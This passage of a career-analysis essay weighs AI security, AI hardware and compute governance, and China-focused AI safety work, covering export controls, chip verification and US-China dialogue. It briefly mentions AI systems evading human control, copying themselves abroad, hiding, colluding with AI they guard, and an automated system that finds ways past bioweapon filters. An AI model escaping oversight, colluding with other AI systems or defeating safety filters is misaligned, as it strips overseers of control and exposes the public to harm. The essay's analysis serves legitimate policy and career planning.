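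She thought several other fields were important but already had more money, staff and attention. They include attacking AI models to find their weaknesses, measuring the models' hacking skills, and securing critical infrastructure such as power grids. About 150 to 200 people worked on securing infrastructure, more than the 120 spread across all five problems on her shortlist. Another 120 to 150 worked on securing code written by AI. These figures count contributors, not full-time jobs.

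Progress on the shortlist usually takes several organizations. A research group defines a problem, engineers build a solution, and companies or regulators adopt it. RAND's security levels have been through part of this process, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. But few organizations outside the frontier companies build what the research groups propose. Chaver thought the field most needed people who know the hardware and software that AI runs on, people who can write standards and persuade others to use them, and mid-career security engineers.

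The lack of a "Key bottleneck" label for AI security in the June 2026 list is poor evidence against these shortages. At the time, 80,000 Hours hadn't yet published its review of the path and referred readers to the older one on information security. The new review says the field is short of people across the board.

### Would companies hire these people anyway?

A frontier company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has an obvious reason to protect it. If the company would otherwise fill a security job with someone equally good, a person who takes it for altruistic reasons adds very little.

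One reader of Bloomfield's review asked why organizations couldn't simply explain their needs to ordinary professionals. Bloomfield replied with two examples. In the first, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to prevent attacks that could derail its mission. The company explained its motives, but the contractors still wrote policies to reassure business customers and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the second, the head of security at a large technology firm suggested that AI companies buy insurance against a breach. Insurance would cover a company's losses but wouldn't protect anyone a thief harmed with the stolen model.

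The reader then suggested that a few specialist consultants could brief ordinary contractors, so the field would need few people. That seems a good solution for small nonprofits with routine needs. It works less well for a frontier company, which constantly makes new decisions about access and testing and can't safely share its secrets with many outsiders.

Commercial incentives also lead companies to buy less security than the danger warrants. In a hypothetical example, a theft would cost a company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a $500 million security upgrade would lower the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. The company would lose money on the upgrade because it would save only $300 million on average, but everyone else would save an average of $7.5 billion. Ladish made the same argument without figures. He thought commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some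 to SL4, but not to SL5.

Hiring one more concerned engineer doesn't change those incentives, but the engineer can still make strong security cheaper, warn managers about risks to outsiders, or help officials write requirements that apply to every competitor. So the objection applies most to routine jobs at rich companies and least to work that no company has a good reason to fund by itself.

### Could better security make a race worse?

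Better security might increase some risks. A company that no longer fears theft may build dangerous systems faster. A government that can keep its models secret may use them to dominate others, and a rival that can't steal them may consider attacking first. Chaver lists the concentration of power and a preemptive strike among these risks, and calls such objections reasonable.

Espionage can slow a race, since a government that learns its rival is far behind has less reason to hurry. But the government could also learn that its rival is ahead, and stealing the rival's model weights would let it catch up at once. A developer that expects its work to leak also gains little from pausing, because others could continue from a copy. Security makes pausing more useful, but the developer still has to choose to do it.

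Some information security jobs are less likely to concentrate power than others. Securing one company's servers mainly protects that company's lead, while tools that let countries check each other's AI training could help them agree to slow down. Someone worried about both theft and concentrated power therefore has reason to prefer working on these verification tools, though the value of that work depends more on whether governments decide to use them.

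### Will AI do the work?

In October 2026 Anthropic reported on a system that automatically looks for ways around the filters meant to keep its models from helping with biological weapons. It compared the system with people who had competed for prizes for finding such flaws. The test covered eight questions and three generations of filters, or 24 combinations. The system beat the best human entry on 23 of them and tied on the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

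The result should seriously worry anyone planning a career in finding flaws of this kind, but breaking through a filter is only a small part of security. A company still has to decide who may enter its data center, whether an employee is trustworthy, and how much inconvenience its researchers will accept. Someone also has to check any AI that guards other AI systems, since it might make the same mistakes as those systems or even cooperate with them.

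Attackers are automating too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Defenders now need people who can direct automated tools and make decisions much faster.

A more extreme objection is that a superintelligent AI would get past any defense, so talented people should work only on alignment. Chaver answers that security is most valuable if dangerous AI arrives before anyone has solved alignment. Even imperfect defenses could then offer protection while people are still trying to solve it.

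The outlook is worse for beginners than for experienced staff. Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate the work of large research teams in some fields as soon as early 2027, before someone starting a security degree now would finish. 80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers quickly master one narrow subject, such as a particular way to verify hardware, or join a research fellowship. Ordinary security jobs, the fallback that helped put this path on the list, are also less secure than they looked in 2023, because companies that automate AI security can automate those jobs too.

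## AI hardware and computing power

Developers need specialized chips to train a model, and a thief who copies its weights still needs such chips to run it. Specialists in AI hardware try to use this dependence to reduce risk. Some help governments decide who may buy or rent advanced chips, and others build tools to show what the chips in a data center are doing.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

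Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can share copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued that computing power is much easier to govern. The paper credited Tim Hwang with being among the first to point out computing power's importance, in 2018, but it became the standard statement of the argument.

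Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in big data centers that use a lot of electricity. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can't recall a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and measure their performance, and a handful of companies dominate the main steps in making them.

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, each machine is the size of a living room and costs $150 million. Inside, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the ultraviolet light that draws the circuits. A country that loses access to these machines can't quickly build its own.

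Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use chips to learn who is building powerful AI, to direct computing power toward beneficial uses, and to enforce rules. The ideas they discussed included an international registry of AI chips and a system that would let a risky training run start only if several parties approved it. They disagreed among themselves about which of these ideas were desirable. They warned that careless controls could invade privacy, leak business secrets or concentrate power, and they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

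Governments have gone furthest with export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips under a worldwide tier system. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. A proposal for the Commerce Department to track exported chips, which would be a step toward a registry, was before the Senate that month. Tools for checking how a data center uses its chips are still prototypes.

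### How Nvidia got below the 2022 limit

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, had to define "advanced." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) used two measurements. One was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The other was a performance score:

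performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, and the bureau would normally refuse it. Nvidia's A100, then a leading chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same design but, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, a slower connection to other chips.

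| | Limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchange with other chips, gigabytes per second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Performance score | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Covered by the 2022 chip limits | | Yes | No |

Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit on connection speed. The bureau had foreseen that a company might slow a chip with software the buyer could remove, so the rule also covered any chip that a user could program to exceed the limit. But the rule did not stop Nvidia from making the connection permanently slower.

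A hardware expert in the office could have calculated how little this would affect a buyer. In an invented example, each step of a training run takes an A100 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of data exchange. On the A800, the exchange takes 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 times as long, or 30 milliseconds, so the step takes 110 milliseconds instead of 100. The buyer can make up for most of this slowdown by buying about 10% more chips. The slowdown would be larger in a run that spends more of its time exchanging data.

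The expert could also have compared the limits with Nvidia's next chip, the H100, which scores about 15,800. Nvidia would have had to cut the H100's calculating speed by about 70% to get below the performance limit. But the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep the full speed and slow only the connection. It altered both chips this way for the Chinese market.

Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had expected the controls to put $400 million in sales at risk each quarter. If the altered chips saved all of that business, Nvidia sold about $1.6 billion worth of them in the year before the bureau changed the test.

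In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using connection speed as a criterion but kept the performance limit, which the A800 exceeded. It also added a limit on "performance density", the performance score divided by the chip's area. According to the National Law Review, the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. For example, a chip that scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimeters has a density of 6. If a manufacturer divided the design into three equal chips, each would score 1,600, far below the performance limit, but would still have a density of 6.

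One more expert might not have prevented the mistake. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials told critics who wanted more consultation with industry that the bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees before the first rule. They said it had needed to act quickly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. After publishing the rule, the bureau worked with the committees to revise the limits. An expert on its own staff could have tested a draft against Nvidia's products without a long consultation, but managers would still have had to act on the results.

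One critic complained that only the few people with expertise in both export rules and semiconductors could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. This career path is supposed to supply people with both kinds of expertise.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The early rules restricted chip shipments but let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet from data centers in other countries. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap. Both parties supported the goal, but the vote didn't change the law by itself. In June, two House members introduced another bill, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

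On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring foreign data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the rule. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

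According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the new rule requires suppliers to get a license if they know a data center will provide more than 12 million points of total performance to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 2,400 A100s, at 4,992 points each. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

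A customer might try to get around this limit by renting 2,000 A100s in each of five unconnected data centers. Each site would provide just under 10 million points, but the customer would have 10,000 chips in total. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data quickly, but it could work well for running a finished model, since each site can serve different users. Regulators will therefore need people who can tell whether data centers are really separate. Hardware specialists can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

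These specialists do not need to work at the bureau that issues the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Someone who joined the bureau to write chip policy might have had little influence on this rule.

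### What hardware specialists do

Export-control staff set limits, review license applications and investigate violations. In 2025, for example, Commerce Department agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed a businesswoman connected to the company, while other staff requested sales records from Nvidia. 80,000 Hours expects governments to create many more regulatory jobs for hardware specialists in the next few years.

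Policy researchers work at think tanks such as CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security. They trace where chips come from, interview engineers and propose rules. Some forecast AI progress, for example by estimating how quickly the computing power a dollar buys is growing. Their forecasts can help officials judge how soon more developers will be able to afford a dangerous model.

Engineers at chip companies and data centers can work on security features or advise officials while keeping their jobs. But 80,000 Hours values most industry jobs mainly as training. It suggests Nvidia as a good place to learn and recommends moving into policy or research later. An experienced engineer can sometimes go straight into a senior policy job, especially with some knowledge of AI governance.

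A much smaller group builds tools for verifying how data centers use their chips.

### Checking what a data center is doing

If the United States and China agreed to stop training new frontier models but kept using the ones they have, each would need to know whether the other was cheating. An inspector walking through a data center would see the same racks of chips whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

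Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British hardware lab working on this problem. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that without better tools, the two governments would probably have to shut data centers down entirely. Both countries would then lose the medical, scientific and commercial benefits of existing AI during a pause, which would make them much less likely to accept one.

Amodo's prototype repeats a data center's work on a separate "verifier" server. The verifier runs the agreed model on the same requests and checks whether the model accounts for all the traffic on the data center's network. If the operator were secretly training a new model across many machines, those machines would have to exchange large amounts of other data, which the verifier couldn't reproduce by running the agreed model. Inspectors would then know something was wrong.

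Building such a system takes unusual skills. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so engineers have to distinguish mismatches caused by rounding from suspicious ones. They also have to stop the operator from tampering with the equipment and the inspectors from using it to steal secrets.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype of a related tool that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs while the company serves real users, which is a more realistic test than one in a laboratory. But Anthropic is testing its own tool on its own computers, so it doesn't have to convince a hostile government.

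Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on verifying how chips are used. If he is right, one more would enlarge the field by 2%. He contrasts this with the billions of dollars the United States spent on Project Vela, a Cold War program to detect nuclear tests. Milton's figure is a personal estimate, and he would benefit from more funding for the field. Still, even twice as many engineers would be a small workforce for a task this important.

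He argues that the work can't wait for a treaty because verification hardware takes a long time to prepare. Engineers have to design it and test its security, both governments have to try to break it, and a factory has to make it. He thinks that if the governments reached a deal next month, the only option would be to shut data centers down.

In their summary of a podcast interview about a possible US-China agreement, Rodriguez and Cox optimistically estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. They put the cost of the first verification hardware at less than $10 billion. The two governments could afford that, but money alone can't quickly produce engineers whom both sides trust.

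### The 2023 career review

80,000 Hours was interested in AI hardware before it studied it as a career. Koehler discussed the value of hardware expertise with an OpenAI researcher in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Grunewald (2023) then wrote the full career review, *Expert in AI hardware*, and the path was on the priority list by the end of that year.

The review recommended the path because chips were essential to AI progress, policymakers were becoming interested in them, and very few experts worked on how they relate to catastrophic risk. In mid-2023 Grunewald estimated that the equivalent of 3 to 12 people worked full-time on hardware-focused forecasts of AI progress, and 10 to 20 on other compute governance projects. He reached these rough figures by asking around and counting the people he knew of. With so few people in the field, even one experienced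 engineer could probably have filled a gap.

Hardware was still fifth in September 2025. A likely reason it wasn't higher is that Grunewald was unsure how useful additional experts would be. Researchers told him the field needed more of them at the time, but it was less clear whether it needed many or would still need them in five years. He also saw a real possibility that people in this field would do harm. The difficulty of becoming an expert doesn't explain the path's position, because the ranking held personal fit constant.

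The hardware path lacks the "Key bottleneck" label, but many of the best jobs for hardware experts, such as setting export limits, are also technical governance jobs, which have it. The missing label is therefore a poor reason for a chip engineer to avoid policy.

### Training that may take too long

The review recommends this path most strongly to people who already know hardware. According to the review, the most useful expertise usually takes years of study or work to gain, and it is unclear whether people without any background should start. A student who begins a four-year degree in computer engineering in 2027, adds a two-year master's degree and works for two years would be ready in 2035. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought access to affordable chips would very likely stay vital for at least five years, and probably longer. Even if it stays vital, the most important rules and agreements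 may be in place before such a student can influence them.

An engineer with ten years at a chip company could apply for a policy fellowship now. A machine learning graduate could learn enough about chips to help with policy research, though probably not enough to design verification hardware. For most other beginners, specializing in hardware is reasonable only if they would want to be hardware engineers anyway, because the degree then leads to good jobs even if the policy jobs never appear.

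### The risk of speeding AI up

People who learn their skills at a chip company may help it make cheaper or faster chips, which would bring dangerous AI systems closer. The likely size of this effect depends on the job. In a made-up example, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, and a team of 100 engineers improves it by an extra 1%. This brings progress forward by about ten days, or roughly two and a half hours per engineer. An engineer who later spends years on useful export rules might easily make up for that, but someone who invented a much better chip could do far more damage.

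Engineers who plan to spend two years in industry may also find it hard to accept a government salary afterward. 80,000 Hours suggests saving more than usual or donating everything above a fixed amount to make the lower income easier to adjust to.

Hardware policy can also do harm even when it works as intended. Restrictions may worsen relations with China or leave too much power with whoever controls the chips, and a government could abuse a system for monitoring computing. The review sensibly advises hardware specialists to discuss their plans with experts in strategy and policy, though those experts disagree about many of the same questions.

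### Better algorithms and weaker controls

Export limits and verification tools are less useful if developers can build dangerous models with fewer chips. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed every year. After five years, training an equally capable model takes 1/32 as much computing power and costs about $3 million. If chips also become twice as cost-effective every two years, the cost falls to about $550,000. Many more groups could then afford to train one, and a limit designed for today's largest data centers wouldn't stop them.

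Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms among the main limits of compute governance, because they let developers reach the same abilities with fewer chips. But developers with more chips can use the better algorithms too, so they will usually reach new and dangerous abilities first. Controls on chips can therefore give governments time to prepare before those abilities spread. How much time depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which hardware forecasters try to measure.

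Some dangerous AI systems may never need many chips. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialized military AI, which they think governments will need other methods to control. A hardware expert can contribute much less to that work than to controlling the largest models.

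## China-focused careers

People in China-focused careers try to influence how carefully Chinese AI developers work and whether China's government would join an agreement on AI. Export controls limit which chips those developers can buy, but they don't determine either of these things. 80,000 Hours has recommended some version of this career since 2018. Critics doubt that outsiders can achieve much, and some think the world would be safer if the United States stayed ahead.

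### From "China specialists" to AI safety in China

Todd and Tse (2018) made the original case for China-focused careers in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. In the summer of 2017, China's State Council had announced a plan to lead the world in AI and build a $150 billion industry by 2030. China was also a major nuclear power and home to nearly a fifth of the world's people, so it mattered for preventing wars and pandemics too. Yet few people in the effective altruism community knew much about China. Organizations that wanted to work with Chinese experts struggled to find anyone who understood both the country and the risks.

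The need was small in absolute terms. 80,000 Hours guessed that the community should have at least ten people who had spent three years studying these subjects or living in China. Four of them might cover AI, two biological risks and two foreign relations. Producing ten would probably require 30 or more people to try the path. The path suited people who were better at the humanities than at quantitative subjects.

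80,000 Hours preferred building a few strong relationships with Chinese experts, and did not want these specialists to promote effective altruism in China. A bad first impression is hard to correct, and an organization that the government blacklisted would probably never recover. Early attempts at translation had gone badly. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, and one possible term for "existential risk" was very close to the title of a computer game.

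In 2022 a narrower path focused on AI replaced "China specialists" in the top ten. 80,000 Hours' guide to the new path, *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022), was written for people who already had a background in China. The path ranked sixth on the 2025 list.

The current version of 80,000 Hours' guide *China-related AI safety and governance* still uses an estimate from 2021 to show that the work is neglected. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worked full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 10% of them worked on coordination between China and the West. That makes fewer than 100 people, so one more would have enlarged the field by at least 1%. AI governance has grown a great deal since then.

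The path had no "Key bottleneck" label in June 2026. 80,000 Hours rates it "Sometimes recommended", meaning that it will be the best option for some people whose fit is especially good, and describes its investigation as shallow. The broader guide from 2018 still has the higher rating, "Recommended". The lower rating is consistent with the path's sixth place in the old ranking, because that ranking assumed equal fit and most readers can't speak Mandarin.

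### The jobs and who can do them

The main jobs differ in where they are and in whom employers will accept.

| Work | Who is best placed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a Chinese AI company | Strong researchers who know the language and culture | It may speed up dangerous AI |
| Safety research at a Chinese university | Researchers with papers at leading AI conferences | Influence on policy comes only with seniority |
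| Policy research at a Chinese think tank | Graduates of top Chinese universities, usually citizens | Few openings for foreigners |
| China analysis at a Western think tank | Mandarin speakers trained in international relations or security | Political tension can limit access to China |
| Translation of AI research and policy | People fluent in both languages | Few full-time jobs |

Possible corporate employers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. 80,000 Hours recommends working under managers who already care about the risks, because it is hard to change a company's attitude from inside. A senior researcher might eventually help write industry standards. Companies also hire for policy and compliance, and DeepSeek has advertised such work under the title "AGI Legal Counsel". As at American companies, some of these jobs look useful to the world but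 mostly help the company succeed.

Universities offer more freedom. Peking University has an alignment lab, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes safety research on frontier systems. An established professor can start a safety project at any well-funded lab.

Most Chinese think tanks are affiliated with the government, so their researchers have a more direct route to officials than many in Washington or London. For example, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the honorary dean of Tsinghua University's institute on international AI governance. Chinese citizenship matters most for jobs at these think tanks.

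Outside China, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, CSET and similar think tanks follow Chinese AI and brief officials on it, with help from translators. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, has pointed out that Western coverage of AI quickly appears in Chinese, while much less Chinese coverage is translated for Western readers. AI can now do much of the translating, so a person who knows which documents matter is probably more useful than one who only translates.

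Some volunteers bring writing on AI safety to Chinese readers. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) supports these projects but expects trouble from a deep cynicism about other people's motives and from a nationalism rooted in past humiliation. alkjash left China at age four and relies on family, popular media and anecdote. Still, the warning resembles the one 80,000 Hours gave in 2018 after its own trouble with translations.

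Think tanks also take part in "track two" dialogues, in which experts meet counterparts from other countries unofficially and can discuss ideas that officials aren't ready to endorse. At one such meeting in Shanghai in 2025, leading Chinese scientists and governance experts agreed that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control. The participants are mostly senior, so a newcomer is more likely to prepare briefings than to join the discussions.

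80,000 Hours estimated that an English speaker needs 6 to 18 months of full-time study to hold a conversation in Mandarin and at least several years to handle formal written Chinese. A beginner who starts in 2027 could be talking to Chinese researchers in 2028 but might not read a policy document comfortably until after 2030.

### The clearance problem

Living in China and making friends there is the best way to understand the country, but it can disqualify a person from working on China for a Western government. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. People have told 80,000 Hours that even a visit might rule someone out of certain government jobs.

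The evidence on whether ties to China make it harder to get a US security clearance is mixed. The Boren Awards, which fund language study abroad for Americans who hope to work for the federal government, list China among their preferred countries. A former reporter for a foreign newspaper in Beijing will probably have less difficulty getting a clearance than someone who worked for an organization tied to the Chinese government. Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are under US trade restrictions, and a job at one of them could be a lasting problem. 80,000 Hours gives no figures on how often agencies refuse clearances for these reasons.

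Chinese citizens face similar barriers. More than six months of study abroad may exclude them from some public-sector jobs at home, such as police posts. American authorities are scrutinizing Chinese researchers more closely, and Britain vets Chinese postgraduates who want to study AI. In 2021 China imposed sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, and barred those it sanctioned from visiting. In October 2025, however, China introduced the K visa to attract foreign scientists and engineers.

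People therefore have to decide fairly early whether to pursue jobs that require a security clearance. An American who wants to advise the National Security Council should ask people who work there before accepting a fellowship in Beijing, and might learn Mandarin outside China instead. An American who wants to organize dialogues or work at a think tank has less to worry about, since 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of think tank jobs to require a clearance. This divide is also a problem for governments, because the officials with access to secret information about Chinese AI will often be those who have spent the least time with the people who build it.

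### Why agreement might need specialists

Supporters of the path argue that caution with AI is a global public good, because a country that slows down to make its systems safer bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs each country that adopts it $30 billion, and that each adoption prevents $20 billion of expected damage in the United States and $20 billion in China. If only one country adopts it, that country loses $10 billion and the other gains $20 billion at no cost. If both adopt it, each pays $30 billion and avoids $40 billion of damage, so each gains $10 billion. But each would gain more by letting the other act alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement that each side can verify.

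Technical tools can do part of the checking, but negotiators also have to know what the other government fears, which of its officials matter and what it means by the terms it uses. The Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argued that talks would succeed if each side learned enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither could use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. People who know both countries could plausibly help achieve this modest aim.

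*Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) suggests that the two countries assess risks jointly, act together against malicious users and expand academic collaboration. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, AI Safety Connect cofounder Nicolas Miailhe proposed starting with a shared way to detect, report and respond to AI incidents (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ["If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"], 澎湃新闻, 2026).

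After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Official talks had been stopped for two years. Neither government agreed to slow anything down.

### What Beijing fears

The value of a China-focused career depends partly on whether Chinese leaders take the danger from AI seriously. Their statements on this in the autumn of 2026 were mixed.

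In September several American AI leaders called for slower development at the frontier. China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering", and state media called it a Cold War tactic. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). According to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart, rather than AI acting on its own.

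Many people in China also trust the state to stop a dangerous AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the view that if an AI went rogue, the authorities could cut its power, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. This confidence is reasonable if the system is confined to a few Chinese data centers, but less so if it has copied itself abroad or learned to hide.

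But the government had also begun to name loss of control as a risk, in an official AI safety framework in 2025 and again in the next version in September 2026. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to the news site ifeng.

On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), or "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". The essay, under the byline Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not intend, which could even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), which suggests that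 the editors stood by it.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reports Sheehan's view in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, with several cautions. The essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence rather than the runaway self-improvement that Americans mean by an explosion. A negotiator who relied on an automatic translation could easily miss this ambiguity.

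The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by starting with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. None of these deals with frontier models. If building trust takes several years, the most dangerous systems may arrive first.

People who favor coordination can fairly conclude that a Chinese official may now discuss extinction without sounding like a foreigner, but not that Beijing is ready to limit its own companies' most advanced work. Skeptics can no longer say that the Chinese establishment regards the whole subject as a Western fantasy.

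### How much can an outsider change?

It is harder to say whether Western readers contributed to this shift or could bring about the next one. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers will act on AI safety when they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He compares this to climate change. China wanted clean energy partly because it imports so much oil and gas, but that can't explain why it is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe that climate change was real and serious, and that the largest carbon emitter should do something about it.

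If Chan is right, the most useful people on this path take part in China's own debate, such as a Tsinghua professor or a safety researcher at DeepSeek. A foreign advocate who presses Beijing to slow down could do harm by making caution look like an American project. Foreigners can still supply evidence, for example by publishing tests that Chinese scientists can repeat on their own models. Analysts can also be useful without influencing Beijing, by explaining China to Western officials.

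80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to have little effect, and says that success, as in its case for working in Washington, requires several things to go right together. It also warns against acting alone, because one person's mistake could damage relationships that others took years to build.

Helping Chinese developers with safety might also make their products more attractive, as safety work did for American companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics believes that Chinese companies are more serious about building human-level and self-improving AI than most people think. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that these companies see themselves as fast followers that can use American work on alignment and security.

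On his account, published Western research already reaches Chinese companies, so a safety researcher doesn't need to move to Hangzhou to deliver it. But a company that relies on others to solve the hard problems may neglect them, and it would then need someone inside who can tell whether a borrowed method works on its own model. By December, Thorbecke (2026) thought, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern. If so, such a person may get a hearing more easily than in earlier years.

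### Is it better for the United States to stay ahead?

Some people who fear AI would rather strengthen the American lead than work with China. They think the United States is more likely to use powerful AI responsibly, or at least that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further. According to Sheehan's summary, he believes that if China reached superintelligence first, it could disable American cyber and nuclear defenses and make the United States permanently subservient.

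Sheehan doubts this. He accepts that the two countries are in a real prisoner's dilemma, but he told Thompson that nuclear security experts find such a decisive advantage very hard to believe. A country that builds a powerful tool it doesn't understand may not be able to use it reliably against a nuclear-armed rival. Neither view has been tested, and the stakes are so high if Bessent is right that some people will act on his view even if they think it unlikely.

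The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it is consistent with a general shortage of chips in China's AI industry.

People who want the US to stay ahead of China can take the gap between them as a sign that the lead is worth protecting. The gap also weakens the claim that American companies can't pause for even a few weeks. It is awkward for supporters of an agreement, because the US has room to slow down but China has reason to suspect any deal that would keep it in second place. In September an account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

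People can find useful work without settling this dispute. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND proposal to secure an American advantage and also build the technology for verifying agreements. Both parts require people who can estimate Chinese developers' capabilities. An analyst who does this well is useful to officials who want to outpace China and to those who want to negotiate with it.

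### Does talk of a race make it worse?

Others reject the choice between cooperating and winning, because they think the idea of a race is itself part of the danger. Thompson often hears the argument in America that the country should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so nothing can be done. People at AI companies repeated this to him after admitting that they weren't experts on China. If each side assumes the other will refuse to slow down, neither will test whether that's true.

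Staff who feel trapped at Anthropic would recognize the reasoning of one AI researcher in China. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote on his blog that AI would probably match his specialized programming within a year. He kept working on AI anyway, because other companies would build the same models and end his career even if he stopped. He also didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply with everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, which had spread widely.

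Changing how people talk wouldn't end the competition. President Trump said after the September summit that he still intended to outpace China. But Liu's rivals include other Chinese companies, and Thorbecke observed that American companies, too, seem to feel the most pressure from one another. So China explains less of the hurry than American executives suggest, and domestic rules for companies could relieve some of it without a treaty. People who hold this view have reason to want more China specialists in journalism and think tanks, where they can check confident statements about what Beijing will never do.

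### Why export controls divide people with the same fear

These disagreements matter most in practice for export controls on chips. People who want more time to make AI safe can still disagree about these controls, which may lengthen the American lead and give companies time to be careful, but may also make an agreement less likely. Qing Yuan blames repeated unilateral controls for dividing the AI supply chain and eroding trust, and argues that this has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The argument appears in an official Chinese journal, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is still evidence of what Beijing would raise in negotiations.

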